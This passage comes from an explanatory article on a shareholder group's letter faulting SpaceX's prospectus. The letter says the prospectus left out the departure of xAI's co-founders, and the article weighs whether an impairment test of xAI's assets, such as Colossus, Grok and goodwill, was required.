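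SpaceX could argue that investors already knew about the departures, because newspapers had covered nearly every co-founder's exit and The Information had reported the wider departures three weeks before the June version of the prospectus. Professional investors are unlikely to have missed these reports, but small investors might have, and a prospectus exists partly so that they don't have to piece a company's story together from the news.

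The omission matters more if, as The Next Web reports, SpaceX said in its listing documents that most of its value would come from AI. Investors would probably want to know that nearly everyone who founded its AI business had left. SpaceX could have disclosed this in a sentence or two and added its own explanation, that Musk was rebuilding the lab on purpose.

By 16 June investors had bought $75 billion of new shares, so SOC's letter could at most affect later disclosures. The SEC declined to comment on an individual company, and SpaceX had not replied when Bloomberg Government published its report that day. SOC said it was waiting for the SEC to publish its comments on the prospectus, to see whether the SEC had asked about the value of xAI's assets.

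### Should SpaceX have tested xAI's assets for impairment?

SOC also argued that the departures might have required an impairment test. Companies usually record an asset at what they paid for it, minus depreciation. If something happens that may have made the asset worth much less, they have to test whether that recorded value, or book value, is still justified.

Suppose a company values a data centre at $10 billion in its accounts, and its largest customer leaves. Under American rules, the company first adds up the cash it still expects the data centre to bring in. If the total is less than $10 billion, the company reduces the book value to what a buyer would pay; otherwise it changes nothing. The reduction counts as a cost in that year's accounts, although no money leaves the company.

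For example, when Musk renamed Twitter in July 2023, the old brand lost its value to the business, and the AI segment recorded an impairment of $3.775 billion. This was 95% of the segment's operating loss for the year.

Losing researchers is different because companies do not list employees as assets on their balance sheets, so SpaceX could not write them down. The departures could lead to an impairment only by reducing the value of a listed asset.

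Colossus is the largest such asset, and its value doesn't depend much on who trains Grok. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to use part of it, which is strong evidence that the chips belonged on the balance sheet. Grok depends far more on the people who left, but SpaceX records the cost of training it as a research and development expense in the year it spends the money, so little or none of Grok's value should be on the balance sheet. The segment also finished amortising some of its acquired technology in 2025, so that technology no longer had any book value.

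Most of the $250 billion price of xAI would not normally have appeared in SpaceX's accounts, so there would be little of it to write down. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer records the difference between the price and the value of the individual assets as goodwill, and has to test it regularly. But SpaceX and xAI had the same controlling owner, and in such cases the buyer normally takes over the assets at their old book values. Some goodwill may remain from Musk's purchase of Twitter, but its value depends more on X's users and advertisers than on the Grok team.

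SpaceX may also have considered an impairment test and decided that it did not need one. SOC objected that the prospectus did not discuss the question at all. Its impairment argument is the weaker part of the letter because there was probably little to write down, whereas its complaint about the missing co-founders does not depend on the balance sheet.
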